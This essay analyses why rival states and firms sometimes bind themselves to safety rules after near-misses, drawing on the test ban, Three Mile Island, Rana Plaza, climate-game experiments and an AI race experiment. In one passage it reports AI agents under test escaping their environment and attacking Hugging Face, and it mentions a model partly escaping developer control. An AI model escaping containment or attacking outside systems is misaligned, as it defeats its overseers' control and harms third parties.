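# How rival producers and states have bound themselves to shared safety rules after a near-miss

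## What counts as a near-miss, a developer and a binding commitment

Rival states and rival firms have sometimes accepted common safety rules after an incident with a dangerous technology frightened all of them. The best-known example is the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Within a year of coming close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed with the United Kingdom to give up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. American electricity companies founded an institute to inspect one another's reactors after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and clothing brands signed contracts on factory safety after the Rana Plaza building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013. Some of these arrangements are still in force, but other promises made after frightening incidents had little effect.

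It is not obvious why any of them held. An incident frightens every rival at once, and each would then prefer that everyone take more care. But each would do better still if only the others did. Two firms with competing products can both add a month of safety tests without either losing ground, but if only one does, the other reaches the market a month ahead. Fear does little to change that incentive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of a race to build artificial general intelligence, makes the starkest version of this argument: a disaster would hurt the leader and the follower alike, so the harm cancels out when a player compares leading with following. In the model, a limited disaster therefore slows nobody unless it is bad enough to make governments impose a new penalty on racing, such as legal liability. This result depends on the assumption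 that the winner takes nearly everything, which is not true of selling electricity or shirts, so the model is a poor guide to the older industries.

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped their closed environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, cited the incident in September when he called for the leading firms to slow down together. By then, more than 1,200 employees of such firms had signed a statement that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

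Here, a developer is a company that trains the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It is more like a reactor operator, a tanker owner or a clothing brand than a state, because it has competitors, answers to courts and cannot sign a treaty.

### The basic terms

A near-miss is an event that came close to causing great harm but caused little. In 1989, for example, a fire at the Vandellós nuclear power station in Spain disabled safety systems without harming people or the environment. How close an event must come is a matter of judgement, because the great harm never happened. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, define a near-miss slightly more narrowly, as an event that had a real prospect of ending in disaster and avoided it only by chance. They also found that people went on to take more risks when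 they saw such an event as a disaster that did not occur, but took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

A focusing event is a sudden incident that puts a known danger at the top of the political agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) recounts how the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The paper builds on a definition by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, one of its co-authors, which requires among other things that officials and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. A near-miss can easily fail that test, because often only the operator's staff hear of it. Birkland prefers to speak of "potential" focusing events, since nobody can predict which ones will prompt a government to act.

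Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint without practising it. While the Americans, the Soviets and the British kept their nuclear tests underground, France went on testing above ground until 1974 and China until 1980 (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*).

Verification is how parties check that the others are complying. A dispute over it nearly prevented the test ban, because the Soviet government regarded foreign inspectors as spies. The negotiators avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspections on Soviet soil, as the JFK Library explains in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

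A voluntary pledge is a public promise with no set penalty for breaking it. In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to suspend nuclear testing while they negotiated, and neither they nor Britain carried out a full-scale test for nearly three years. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed with underground tests the same month. Kimball and Boese report that the four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962.

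A binding commitment is a promise whose breach has consequences that the promiser cannot waive. A court, an authority, an insurer or the other parties may impose them. A tanker owner who has contracted to pay for oil spills has made such a commitment, because a tribunal can order the payment even if the owner regrets the contract.

### Four grades of trigger

Many of the precedents that people cite for agreement after a near-miss did not follow a near-miss. The talk of "warning shots" in AI shows how easily people confuse near-misses with disasters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses the term for a limited disaster that would serve as a "Chernobyl moment", but Chernobyl was about as bad as a reactor accident can be.

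*The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*, a leaflet of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sets out seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. The Vandellós fire, which the agency describes as a near accident, is at level 3, Three Mile Island is at level 5 and Chernobyl is at level 7. On this scale, Three Mile Island was about a hundred times as severe as the Vandellós fire, and Chernobyl was about a hundred times as severe as Three Mile Island. The scale covers only civil nuclear and radiation events, so a wider comparison needs a rougher scale, for which four grades are enough.

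The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was a near-miss because it killed few people but could have killed many millions. It fits the plain definition better than the one Tinsley and colleagues use, since the two governments stepped back through negotiation and not by luck alone. The test ban that followed the crisis had been under discussion since 1955, when talks began amid public alarm over fallout, according to the US National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

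Three Mile Island was an accident that did little harm. Part of a reactor core in Pennsylvania melted, so the equipment actually failed rather than only coming close to failure. The IAEA bases its rating of the event on the damage to the core, not on its effects on people or the environment.

Chernobyl and Rana Plaza were disasters. The 1986 explosion at the Soviet reactor spread radioactive material across much of Europe, and the building collapse in Bangladesh killed more than 1,100 people. A near-miss has no victims, whereas after a disaster victims and their families press for redress and governments may act even if the industry objects.

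The war of 1939–45, which led to the European Coal and Steel Community, was a different kind of event from a near-miss. It had destroyed or replaced governments across the continent, and West Germany was still under Allied occupation when it signed the founding treaty in 1951. The terms states accepted under those conditions are weak evidence of what rivals will accept after a near-miss that leaves them unharmed.

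Some triggers fall between the grades or outside them. The ozone hole, which scientists reported in 1985, was a discovery about slow damage. That makes it closer to what students of policy call an indicator (a measurement that reveals a worsening problem) than to a focusing event. AI incidents can be hard to grade because their severity is unclear. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) gives the example of a model that partly escapes its developer's control without improving itself. One remedy, which *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) attributes to a researcher named Ortega, is for developers to settle in advance which events they must report. The attack on Hugging Face probably belongs in the same grade as Three Mile Island, because the safeguards failed and the agents broke into a real company, but no great harm is known to have followed.

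### Four ways to bind, and the pledge that does not

A treaty binds states in international law, but there is usually no court to punish a state that breaks it. The test ban treaty, for example, sets no penalty in the text that the National Archives reproduce. It has unlimited duration, and a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. If one party cheats, the others' main remedy is to resume testing. Such a treaty lasts only as a self-enforcing agreement, one that each party prefers to keep as long as the others do.

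The response to a breach is the same as it was under the pledge of 1958, but the treaty adds two constraints. A government that wants to leave must give the others three months' notice, and no party can weaken the rules alone, because an amendment needs a majority that includes all three original parties. A treaty of this kind is still the weakest of the four forms.

A supranational authority is a body above the member states whose decisions bind them, or their firms, without a fresh vote of each state. A government cannot undo a decision by changing its mind. The six founders of the Coal and Steel Community created such an authority, the High Authority, to govern their coal and steel industries. *The expiry of the ECSC Treaty*, by the Luxembourg research centre CVCE, stresses the High Authority's independence and its power to make decisions by its own procedure.

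Firms can make enforceable contracts, which states mostly cannot. They can promise one another, or a trade union, to meet a standard, and agree that arbitrators will decide disputes and courts will enforce the award. The difficulty is competition law, which forbids rivals to agree to restrict output, prices or innovation. Subscribers to AI services have already sued four developers over their alleged agreement to slow down, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

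Private parties can sanction a firm by withholding something it needs. An insurer can refuse to cover an operator that fails its inspections, or a buyer can refuse to deal with it. Nuclear power is well suited to such sanctions because, as *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes, the law in many countries makes the operator liable for an accident and requires it to carry insurance or a government indemnity. Where insurance is compulsory, the insurer's conditions are almost as binding as the law.

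A firm that breaks a voluntary pledge risks only its reputation. Six technology companies signed such a pledge, the White House accord on AI, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Incumbent Advantage*, an article in the newsletter AI Central, reports that the accord is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout and has no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. The newsletter is hostile to the companies, which it accuses of writing rules to suit themselves, but anyone can check these features against the text. A firm whose customers care about safety may fear damage to its reputation more than a modest fine, but it can dispute what it promised or wait for attention to move on. A pledge can also become binding later, for example if an insurer makes membership of a scheme a condition of cover.

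### What durable means

A commitment is durable if the parties still keep it after public alarm has faded and the membership or the governments have changed. The economist Anthony Downs described in 1972 how, as DeLeo and colleagues summarise it, concern rises sharply after an event and then falls as people see what the remedies cost. Parties may keep a rule for the first year or two only because of that alarm.

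The test ban meets this standard. Kimball and Boese observe that it outlasted the Soviet Union, one of its three founders. The Coal and Steel Community also meets it, although it no longer exists, because its treaty ran for the full fifty years its founders agreed to, from 23 July 1952 to 23 July 2002.

However, states can refrain from testing even when a treaty banning it is not legally in force. States adopted a second treaty in 1996 to ban underground tests as well, but it has never entered into force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. Yet the world has seen fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). That restraint looks fragile, because Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 and both Russia and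 the United States threatened to test again in late 2025.

A rule can also last because it demands little, so sixty years of compliance with it may be less of an achievement than ten years of compliance with a more demanding rule. The superpowers kept the 1963 test ban partly because they could go on developing weapons through underground tests, and Kennedy had promised his generals a vigorous underground programme in return for their support.

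### The main cases

The table lists the cases in the order of their triggers, with the grade of each in brackets. Only the test ban followed a near-miss in the strict sense. Every case ended in some agreement, so the table cannot show how often a scare passed without one.

| Trigger | Parties | Instrument | Who could punish a breach | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War, 1939–45 (war) | Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, West Germany | European Coal and Steel Community, a treaty with a supranational authority | The High Authority, later the European Commission | 1952–2002, its full term |
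| Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 (near-miss) | United States, Soviet Union, United Kingdom; later more than 120 states | Limited Test Ban Treaty | The other parties, by testing again | Since 1963 |
| Torrey Canyon oil spill off Cornwall, 1967 (disaster) | Tanker owners and oil companies | Two contracts on payment for spills, TOVALOP and CRISTAL | Claimants, through arbitration | 1969–1997 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 (accident with little harm) | American nuclear operators | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, with inspection by peers | The operators' insurer, with the federal regulator in the background | Since 1979 |
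| Bhopal gas leak in India, 1984 (disaster) | Chemical manufacturers | Responsible Care, at first a voluntary pledge | Nobody, by any set penalty | Since 1985 |
| Ozone hole, 1985 (slow damage, outside the grades) | At first some two dozen states, later all | Montreal Protocol, a treaty | The other parties, through limits on trade | Since 1989 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 (disaster) | States with and without nuclear power | Treaties on notification and assistance (1986) and on nuclear safety (1994) | Nobody, beyond criticism from the other parties | Since 1986 |
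| Rana Plaza, 2013 (disaster) | Clothing brands and trade unions | Bangladesh Accord, an enforceable contract | Arbitrators, with courts behind them | Since 2013, through successor agreements |
| AI incidents of 2026 (accidents with little harm) | Six American technology companies | White House accord, a voluntary pledge | Nobody | Since September 2026 |

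## Why a near-miss alone does not bind rivals: theory and laboratory experiments

A near-miss can convince a whole industry that it needs a safety rule, yet each firm may still be better off breaking the rule. A small numerical example shows why, and how large a penalty would make firms obey.

### Five firms and one safeguard

Suppose five firms run the same dangerous process. Each can save $2 million a year by skipping a safeguard, but doing so slightly raises the chance of an accident. An accident at any one firm costs each of the five $100 million, because customers and governments turn against the whole industry.

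At first the firms believe that each skipped safeguard adds 0.2% to the chance of an accident. The expected loss to the industry is 0.2% of 500, or 1. Skipping saves 2, so a rule against it would cost more than the expected loss it prevented.

A near-miss then persuades the firms that the added chance is 1%. Each skipped safeguard now costs the industry an expected 5 and saves only 2, so all five firms would gain from a rule. But a firm that skips its safeguard bears only a fifth of that loss, so it saves 2, loses 1 and gains 1 overall, whatever the other four do. If all five follow this reasoning, each saves 2 but faces an expected loss of 5, leaving it 3 worse off than if they had all taken care.

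A fine can remove the incentive to skip a safeguard. If inspectors catch one skipped safeguard in four and the fine is 4, skipping carries an expected fine of 1, which cancels the gain. That leaves the firm indifferent, so the fine must be slightly higher or the inspections more frequent to deter it. The fine can still be far smaller than the damage from an accident, because the expected fine only has to cover the difference between what the firm saves and what it already stands to lose.

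Above 2%, the firms need no agreement. Each firm uses the safeguard out of self-interest, because a firm that skips it loses more than 2 itself.

| Believed added chance of an accident | Expected loss to the industry | Expected loss to the firm that skips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1 | 0.2 | A rule is not worth having |
| 1% | 5 | 1 | A rule is worth having, but each firm gains by breaking it |
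| 2.5% | 12.5 | 2.5 | Each firm takes care without a rule |

A rule is therefore both useful and hard to keep when firms believe the chance of an accident is between 0.4% and 2%. With ten firms instead of five, a rule would become useful at 0.2%, because an accident would hurt twice as many firms. It would still be hard to keep up to 2%, because each firm would be no more willing to obey it.

The firms might manage without inspectors if they deal with one another year after year. Suppose they agree that if anyone cheats, all of them will drop the safeguard for the following year. The cheat gains 1 this year and loses 3 the next, so the threat deters cheating if the others always notice. If they notice only one breach in four, the expected loss falls to 0.75, less than the gain, and cheating is worthwhile again. The threat is also hard to believe, because each of the four honest firms would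 also lose 3 by carrying it out. They would be tempted to forgive the cheat, and a firm that expects forgiveness has little reason to keep the safeguard.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied which treaties would survive if nobody could force states to join and states made only threats they would actually carry out. He found that such a treaty can keep many members when cooperation adds little to what states would do anyway, but tends to keep only a few when cooperation would bring large gains.

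### Near-misses that reassure

A near-miss can make firms less worried, although the example assumes the opposite. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked participants, including students and NASA employees and contractors, to rate the manager of a space mission that had ended in success, failure or a near-miss. Both the students and the NASA group rated the manager who had escaped disaster by luck about as highly as the one who had succeeded, and well above the one who had failed.

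In further experiments, paid students ran a simulated vehicle on Mars and had to decide whether to drive when conditions threatened its wheels. All of them saw data on past failures, but only some also read a paragraph about earlier near-misses. Those who read it chose the riskier option more often. Some of this may have been reasonable, since surviving a hazard is weak evidence that it is smaller than it looked. Dillon and Tinsley mainly attribute the effect to near-misses making the danger feel smaller, even when people's estimates of the odds had not changed.

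Decisions about storms follow the same pattern. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), people who learned of earlier lucky escapes were less likely to buy flood insurance. In the later work, Tinsley and colleagues found that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. They studied decisions about a house in a hurricane's path, a cruise and an oil rig facing a dangerous storm.

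If a near-miss makes the firms complacent, and they lower their estimate of the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.2%, they move back to a higher row of the table, where they see no point in a rule. Rivals may also read the same event differently. A firm whose own safeguards stopped the accident has some reason to present the event as proof that they work, while its competitors see how close the firm came to disaster. An agreement among all five firms requires most of them to see the event as a close call.

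Most of this evidence comes from written scenarios, not from people who lived through the event. An engineer who has heard an alarm may react more strongly than a student who reads about one. Still, NASA staff made the same judgement as the students, so expertise alone does not seem to prevent the mistake.

### When fear of a shared loss is enough

Several experiments tell people what the risk is, so they do not have to interpret the danger themselves. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put students in groups of six and gave each €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing that money, depending on the group.

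Ten groups played at each level of risk. Five reached the target at 90%, one at 50% and none at 10%.

The low figures at 10% and 50% risk are not surprising. A player who paid a fair share of €20 into a successful fund kept €20. If nobody paid anything, each player kept an average of €36 at 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. Cooperation therefore left players worse off at 10% and no better off at 50%. The result at 90% is more striking, because half the groups failed even though success would have left every member much better off. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that used the 90% version as its baseline, adds that money in a successful fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate, so the players also had a small charitable motive.

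In those games the risk stayed the same throughout, whereas a near-miss changes people's view of a risk they already live with. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* reports an experiment closer to that situation. Participants played one round a day for 28 days in groups of six that changed daily, and each group needed 300 of its combined 600 points to avoid a possible loss. After two weeks, the chance of loss rose from 60% to 90% for some participants and fell from 90% to 60% for others. The higher risk produced stronger norms of cooperation, and these norms eroded more slowly when the risk changed. If that holds outside the laboratory, habits formed during a frightening period might persist after the fear fades.

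A general sense of danger seems to do less to make people cooperate against an unrelated threat. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* repeated the month-long game during the Covid-19 pandemic and found that participants contributed about as much as earlier participants had before it.

### Why it matters where the danger lies

Fear can hold an agreement together if everyone knows exactly how much restraint will prevent the disaster. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, concluded that treaties can then coordinate states easily, provided that avoiding the catastrophe is worth much more than it costs. In his phrase, "nature herself" enforces the agreement, because any state that relaxes its restraint brings the catastrophe on itself and the others don't need to punish it.

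He also concluded that cooperation usually collapses when nobody knows where the threshold is, but not when the only uncertainty is how bad the catastrophe would be. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested both claims in the laboratory and confirmed them. Groups nearly always acted together to avoid a threshold whose location they knew, even when the damage from crossing it was uncertain. When the location was uncertain, each player again gained by free-riding.

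A second experiment shows how much uncertainty about a tipping point it takes for cooperation to fail. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would cooperate when uncertainty was below a certain level and fail to when it was above. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), each of ten players could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each, and contribute them to the group. Each contributed chip paid every player €0.05. If the group contributed too few, every player lost €15.

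The dividing line comes from the same comparison as in the five-firm example. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, its price less the €0.05 it would have returned. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and everyone else contributes a fair share, holding one back costs that player €15, far more than it saves. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one chip changes the chance of disaster by about one percentage point, which is worth only €0.15 to the player, so the player gains by holding back. Narrowing the range to 140–160 raises that value to €0.75, still less than the saving. At 145–155 it reaches €1.50, and the player does better by contributing.

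Eight in ten groups avoided the loss when they knew the threshold. None did when they knew only that it lay within 100–200, 135–165 or 140–160, but four in ten did when the range was 145–155. The players were evidently responding to something close to this calculation. Even at 145–155, where it favoured contributing, most groups failed, because contributing makes sense only for a player who trusts the others to contribute too.

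Rivals rarely learn from a near-miss how much more risk they can take before a disaster. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the American and Soviet governments knew that a nuclear war could start by mistake, but not how many more confrontations they could survive. Reactor operators face the same uncertainty after a near-meltdown.

Hurlstone and his co-authors tested what happens when better information arrives late. They had 240 people in Australia play a game similar to the one by Milinski's team. The expected threshold was $120, and if a group fell short, each player lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold from the start, while the others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, without warning, the experimenters told some of the uncertain groups that the range had narrowed to $84–156, and others that it had narrowed to $108–132.

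Nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold contributed at least $120. Three of ten did so with no warning, four of ten after the vague warning and seven of ten after the precise one. With only ten groups in each condition, the difference between three and seven could be chance. The rise in contributions after the precise warning was statistically significant but brief. Contributions jumped in the round when the warning came, then gradually declined. Only two of the ten groups that received the precise warning contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed safety, although this required just $22 from each player.

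The players in these games could make pledges that nobody enforced. Hurlstone and colleagues report that when the threshold is certain, groups' proposals, players' pledges and their actual payments stay close together. When it is uncertain, players pledge less than they propose and then pay less than they pledge. Pledges helped in an earlier experiment with a known threshold, because richer players could use them to signal that they would cover what poorer players could not afford. A voluntary pledge can be enough when each party already wants to do its part and only needs to know that the others will, but it is much weaker when each would gain by going back on its word.

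### What a race adds

In the five-firm example, skipping the safeguard saves a firm the same amount whatever its rivals do. In a race, it also helps the firm get ahead. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play pairs of companies competing for "technological supremacy", and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player chose a safe step, worth 1, or an unsafe step, worth 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

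Unsafe steps also earned more in each round, but a winner who had taken them might lose everything. The risk rose with the share of unsafe steps, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% for a player who took only unsafe steps. The two researchers predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but players chose the unsafe step about 56% of the time in both cases. At 10%, they chose it 64% of the time. The unsafe share was therefore only eight percentage points lower at 90% than at 10%, and even that comparison is shaky because the experimenters collected the three sets of data at different times from groups with different mixes of nationality.

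Much of the temptation to take an unsafe step comes from the prize. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose the safe step tie and earn 59 units each. If one takes a single unsafe step and the other never responds, the first wins outright and earns about 99 units on average, even when the maximum risk is 90%. A near-miss that makes the technology look more dangerous does little to offset a reward of that size. The model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also implies this.

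The rival's last move predicted a player's choice better than the level of risk did. The odds that a player would choose the unsafe option roughly doubled after a rival's unsafe step, whereas a player's general taste for gambling did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. The evidence is weaker for the effect in their title, that falling behind makes people reckless. It was barely statistically significant in one of the two fullest versions of the analysis and not significant in the other.

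If players do copy one another, the first steps of a race matter a great deal. The researchers simulated a population of players using four simple strategies. At a maximum risk of 90%, the most successful strategy was to start safely and then copy the rival. At 10%, it was to choose unsafe every time. Copying can protect safety only if each player sees what the other did. Players in the experiment could see every move, but rival firms usually keep such decisions secret.

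### What can close the gap

The theories of industry self-regulation describe ways to increase the penalty for breaking a rule, but they differ in who imposes the penalty and how long it lasts.

In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), a study of the chemical industry and its Responsible Care programme, Michael Barnett and Andrew King argue that firms in an industry share a reputation because outsiders often cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, so an accident at one damages them all. This is why every firm in the example loses 100 after an accident. Careful firms therefore have a strong reason to want a rule, but careless firms have much less reason to obey it, because their rivals share the damage.

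A scheme that helps the public tell firms apart changes this. If the firm responsible for an accident lost 300 instead of 100, an added 1% chance of an accident would cost it 3 on average, more than the 2 it saves by skipping precautions, so it would take care without a fine. "Fences" in the title refers to separating firms in this way, but an industry that stresses its common standards may make its members look more alike.

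In *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski describe a voluntary programme as a club that offers its members something outsiders lack, such as a name that customers and regulators trust. Losing membership then works like a fine. In the example, a membership worth a little more than 4 would be enough to deter a firm from skipping the safeguard if the club had a one-in-four chance of catching and expelling it. A club that never expels anyone has no such deterrent. It also invites adverse selection, because weak enforcement tends to attract the worst performers, who want the cover of membership. Prakash and Potoski therefore stress outside audits, public disclosure and penalties.

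The value of a club depends on other people's attention. Customers may look for a safety label in the year after an accident and ignore it five years later, which reduces the penalty for expulsion even if the rules stay the same. An insurer that makes membership a condition of coverage, as happened with American nuclear operators, keeps that penalty high after the public has lost interest.

The threat of regulation is the expectation that government will impose rules if an industry does not discipline itself. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled it in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, citizens who want a law must first spend time and money organising a campaign. Firms can prevent the campaign by improving just enough that it is no longer worthwhile. If a law would be worth 5 to the citizens and the campaign would cost them 3, the firms must offer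 improvements worth only slightly more than 2. A well-publicised incident lowers the cost of campaigning because the press and the victims do part of the work. If the cost falls to 1, the firms must offer more than 4.

When firms adopt safety rules to head off a law, they have reason to offer less once the incident has faded and campaigning for the law has become expensive again, unless they have bound themselves in the meantime. Heading off the law also benefits every firm in the industry, including those that contributed nothing, so the threat of a law can create a new free-rider problem. The threat works best when a breach by one firm would be enough to trigger the law for all of them, because a firm considering cheating then has its own reason to comply.

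People often dislike giving others the power to punish them, even when they would benefit from it. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach studied this in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006). Their 84 participants played thirty rounds of a game in which each could contribute to a common fund that benefited their group. Before every round, each chose to join either a group with no penalties or one whose members could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Each token spent on punishment reduced the target's earnings by three tokens.

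Only about a third of participants chose the group with penalties at first. By the end, more than nine in ten had joined it, and they contributed almost everything they had. Contributions in the other group fell to nearly nothing. Participants could see what people earned in both groups, and many moved to the one where people earned more. Firms that reject enforcement immediately after a near-miss might therefore accept it later if they can see an enforced scheme succeed elsewhere.

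However, the comparison has a serious weakness. In the experiment, only members of a group benefited from its fund, so the free-riders soon had nobody left to exploit, whereas a firm that stays out of a safety agreement still benefits when its rivals have fewer accidents. The experiment is therefore more like a club whose valuable label benefits only its members than an industry whose firms all share one risk.

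### Why the opening after an incident is short

All of these remedies take time to negotiate, and the political scientist John Kingdon explained why time is short. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described a "policy window", a short period in which officials recognise a problem, someone has a workable proposal and the political mood favours action. The window closes when people feel they have dealt with the problem or when their effort fails. It can also close if another event takes over the news or the officials who cared about the issue leave. Few governments can design a new institution in that time, so the proposals that succeed tend to be ones somebody had prepared earlier.

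Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997) and found that an incident affects policy more when organised groups are ready to use it. Environmental groups could campaign on an oil spill, but there was no comparable movement for hurricanes. A near-miss is at a disadvantage because it leaves no victims to organise and often no pictures to broadcast.

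In the five-firm example, a rule adopted after a near-miss stops working once the firms' fear fades. Suppose the firms adopt the fine of 4 while they believe the added chance of an accident is 1%, but after some quiet years they again believe it is 0.2%. Skipping the safeguard now saves 2 and carries an expected loss of 0.2 and an expected fine of 1, so every firm will skip it and pay the occasional fine. The fine would have had to be above 7.2 to keep them using the safeguard. Rivals who want a lasting rule therefore need to set the penalty while they are still afraid, and set it higher than they need at the time. They also need to put repeal beyond their own control, because at 0.2% they would all vote to abolish the rule.

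### Whether high compliance means much

Most states obey many international agreements that have weak penalties. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that this is because states mostly sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. On their account, such compliance does not show that penalties matter less than this arithmetic implies. They measured an agreement's "depth" by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it, and expected deeper agreements to need stronger enforcement.

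The five firms would be such a case if the safeguard cost only 0.5 a year. Each would keep it after the near-miss to avoid its own expected loss of 1. Every firm would therefore comply with an agreement requiring the safeguard, but the agreement would not have changed their behavior.

In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, whose work the three were criticising, blamed states' broken promises on unclear wording, a lack of money or skilled staff, and the time that change takes, more than on deliberate cheating. Penalties do little about these problems, while advice and regular reporting may help. This explanation is persuasive for a government that cannot afford inspectors, but less so for five well-run companies that understand the rule and would profit by ignoring it.

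In the experiments with known thresholds, successful groups gave up a large part of their money without any penalty for refusing, because each member could see that one defection would bring on the loss. Obedience without enforcement therefore does not prove that a promise was shallow. But this evidence applies only when the parties know where the danger lies, and after most near-misses they do not. In those cases, Downs and his co-authors were right that the compliance rate is of little use without an estimate of what the parties would have done had there been no agreement.

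### What student subjects and small stakes cannot show

The players in these experiments had little money at stake. The race experiment paid £2 for taking part and at most £5 more, and the climate games put about €40 at stake. Larger sums might make people more careful, but firms also differ from students in ways that could make them less careful. A company cannot lose more than it is worth. If each firm in the example were worth only 50, an accident that did 100 of damage would cost its owners 50. They would then take care unprompted only if carelessness raised the chance of an accident by more than 4 percentage points, instead of 2. The manager who makes the decision may lose even less, because they may have changed jobs before the accident happens.

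Governments and companies also act through representatives. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues let groups elect a representative to play for them and later vote them out. The groups tended to elect selfish players, who contributed less than their share and left fairer opponents to make up the difference. Players could still reach the targets, but they shared the burden less equally. A negotiator who answers to shareholders or voters may drive a harder bargain than the same person would alone.

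The experimenters also told players the probability of disaster, or at least its range, and in most of the group games players could see each other's contributions. After a real near-miss, rivals dispute how dangerous it was and whether the others are telling the truth, so the games may make cooperation look easier than it is. They may also make it look harder, because the players were mostly anonymous strangers who could not consult lawyers or draw on years of earlier dealings.

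The differences between versions of a game are more useful than the success rates. Half the groups succeeded at 90% risk, but that is no reason to expect half of all industries to do so. Uncertainty about the threshold, however, undermined cooperation in several experiments on two continents, and the reason should apply equally to a firm weighing its own costs and benefits. None of these games let frightened players sign a court-enforceable contract, so evidence on such contracts has to come from the historical cases.

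## Treaties between states after the Cuban Missile Crisis, Chernobyl and the ozone hole

No court could enforce the treaties that states signed after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Chernobyl disaster and the discovery of the ozone hole. Some still changed what governments and firms did for decades, while others required so little that governments seldom had reason to break them.

### A direct line between two capitals

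During the crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive while their forces stood ready for war. On 20 June 1963, American and Soviet diplomats in Geneva signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set up a hotline between the two governments. Each government promised to keep the line working on its own territory and to deliver any message promptly to its leader.

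The hotline linked teleprinters in Moscow and Washington, although films usually show a red telephone. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so each government gave the other printers for its own alphabet. Each also supplied the code tapes needed to decode its messages.

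Both governments had proposed better communications between their leaders before the crisis. An American draft treaty of April 1962 included "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government. Soviet diplomats added a similar clause to their own draft in July, but would not separate it from their plan for general disarmament, which had little prospect of success. In December, two months after the crisis, the United States suggested that governments could adopt such measures one at a time, and the two governments signed an agreement six months later. The crisis seems to have persuaded both of them to stop holding back a small, useful measure for the sake of general disarmament.

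The memorandum sets no penalty for cutting the line, but the agreement is self-enforcing because a government that cannot reach its rival in an emergency endangers itself. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the line to prevent a misunderstanding about its fleet movements in the Mediterranean. The two governments used it again during the war of 1973. They modernised the line under three later agreements. Under the second, the *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1984), they added fax machines that could send maps and charts. Russia inherited the Soviet end. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that a secure line between the two presidents existed but was not in use at the time.

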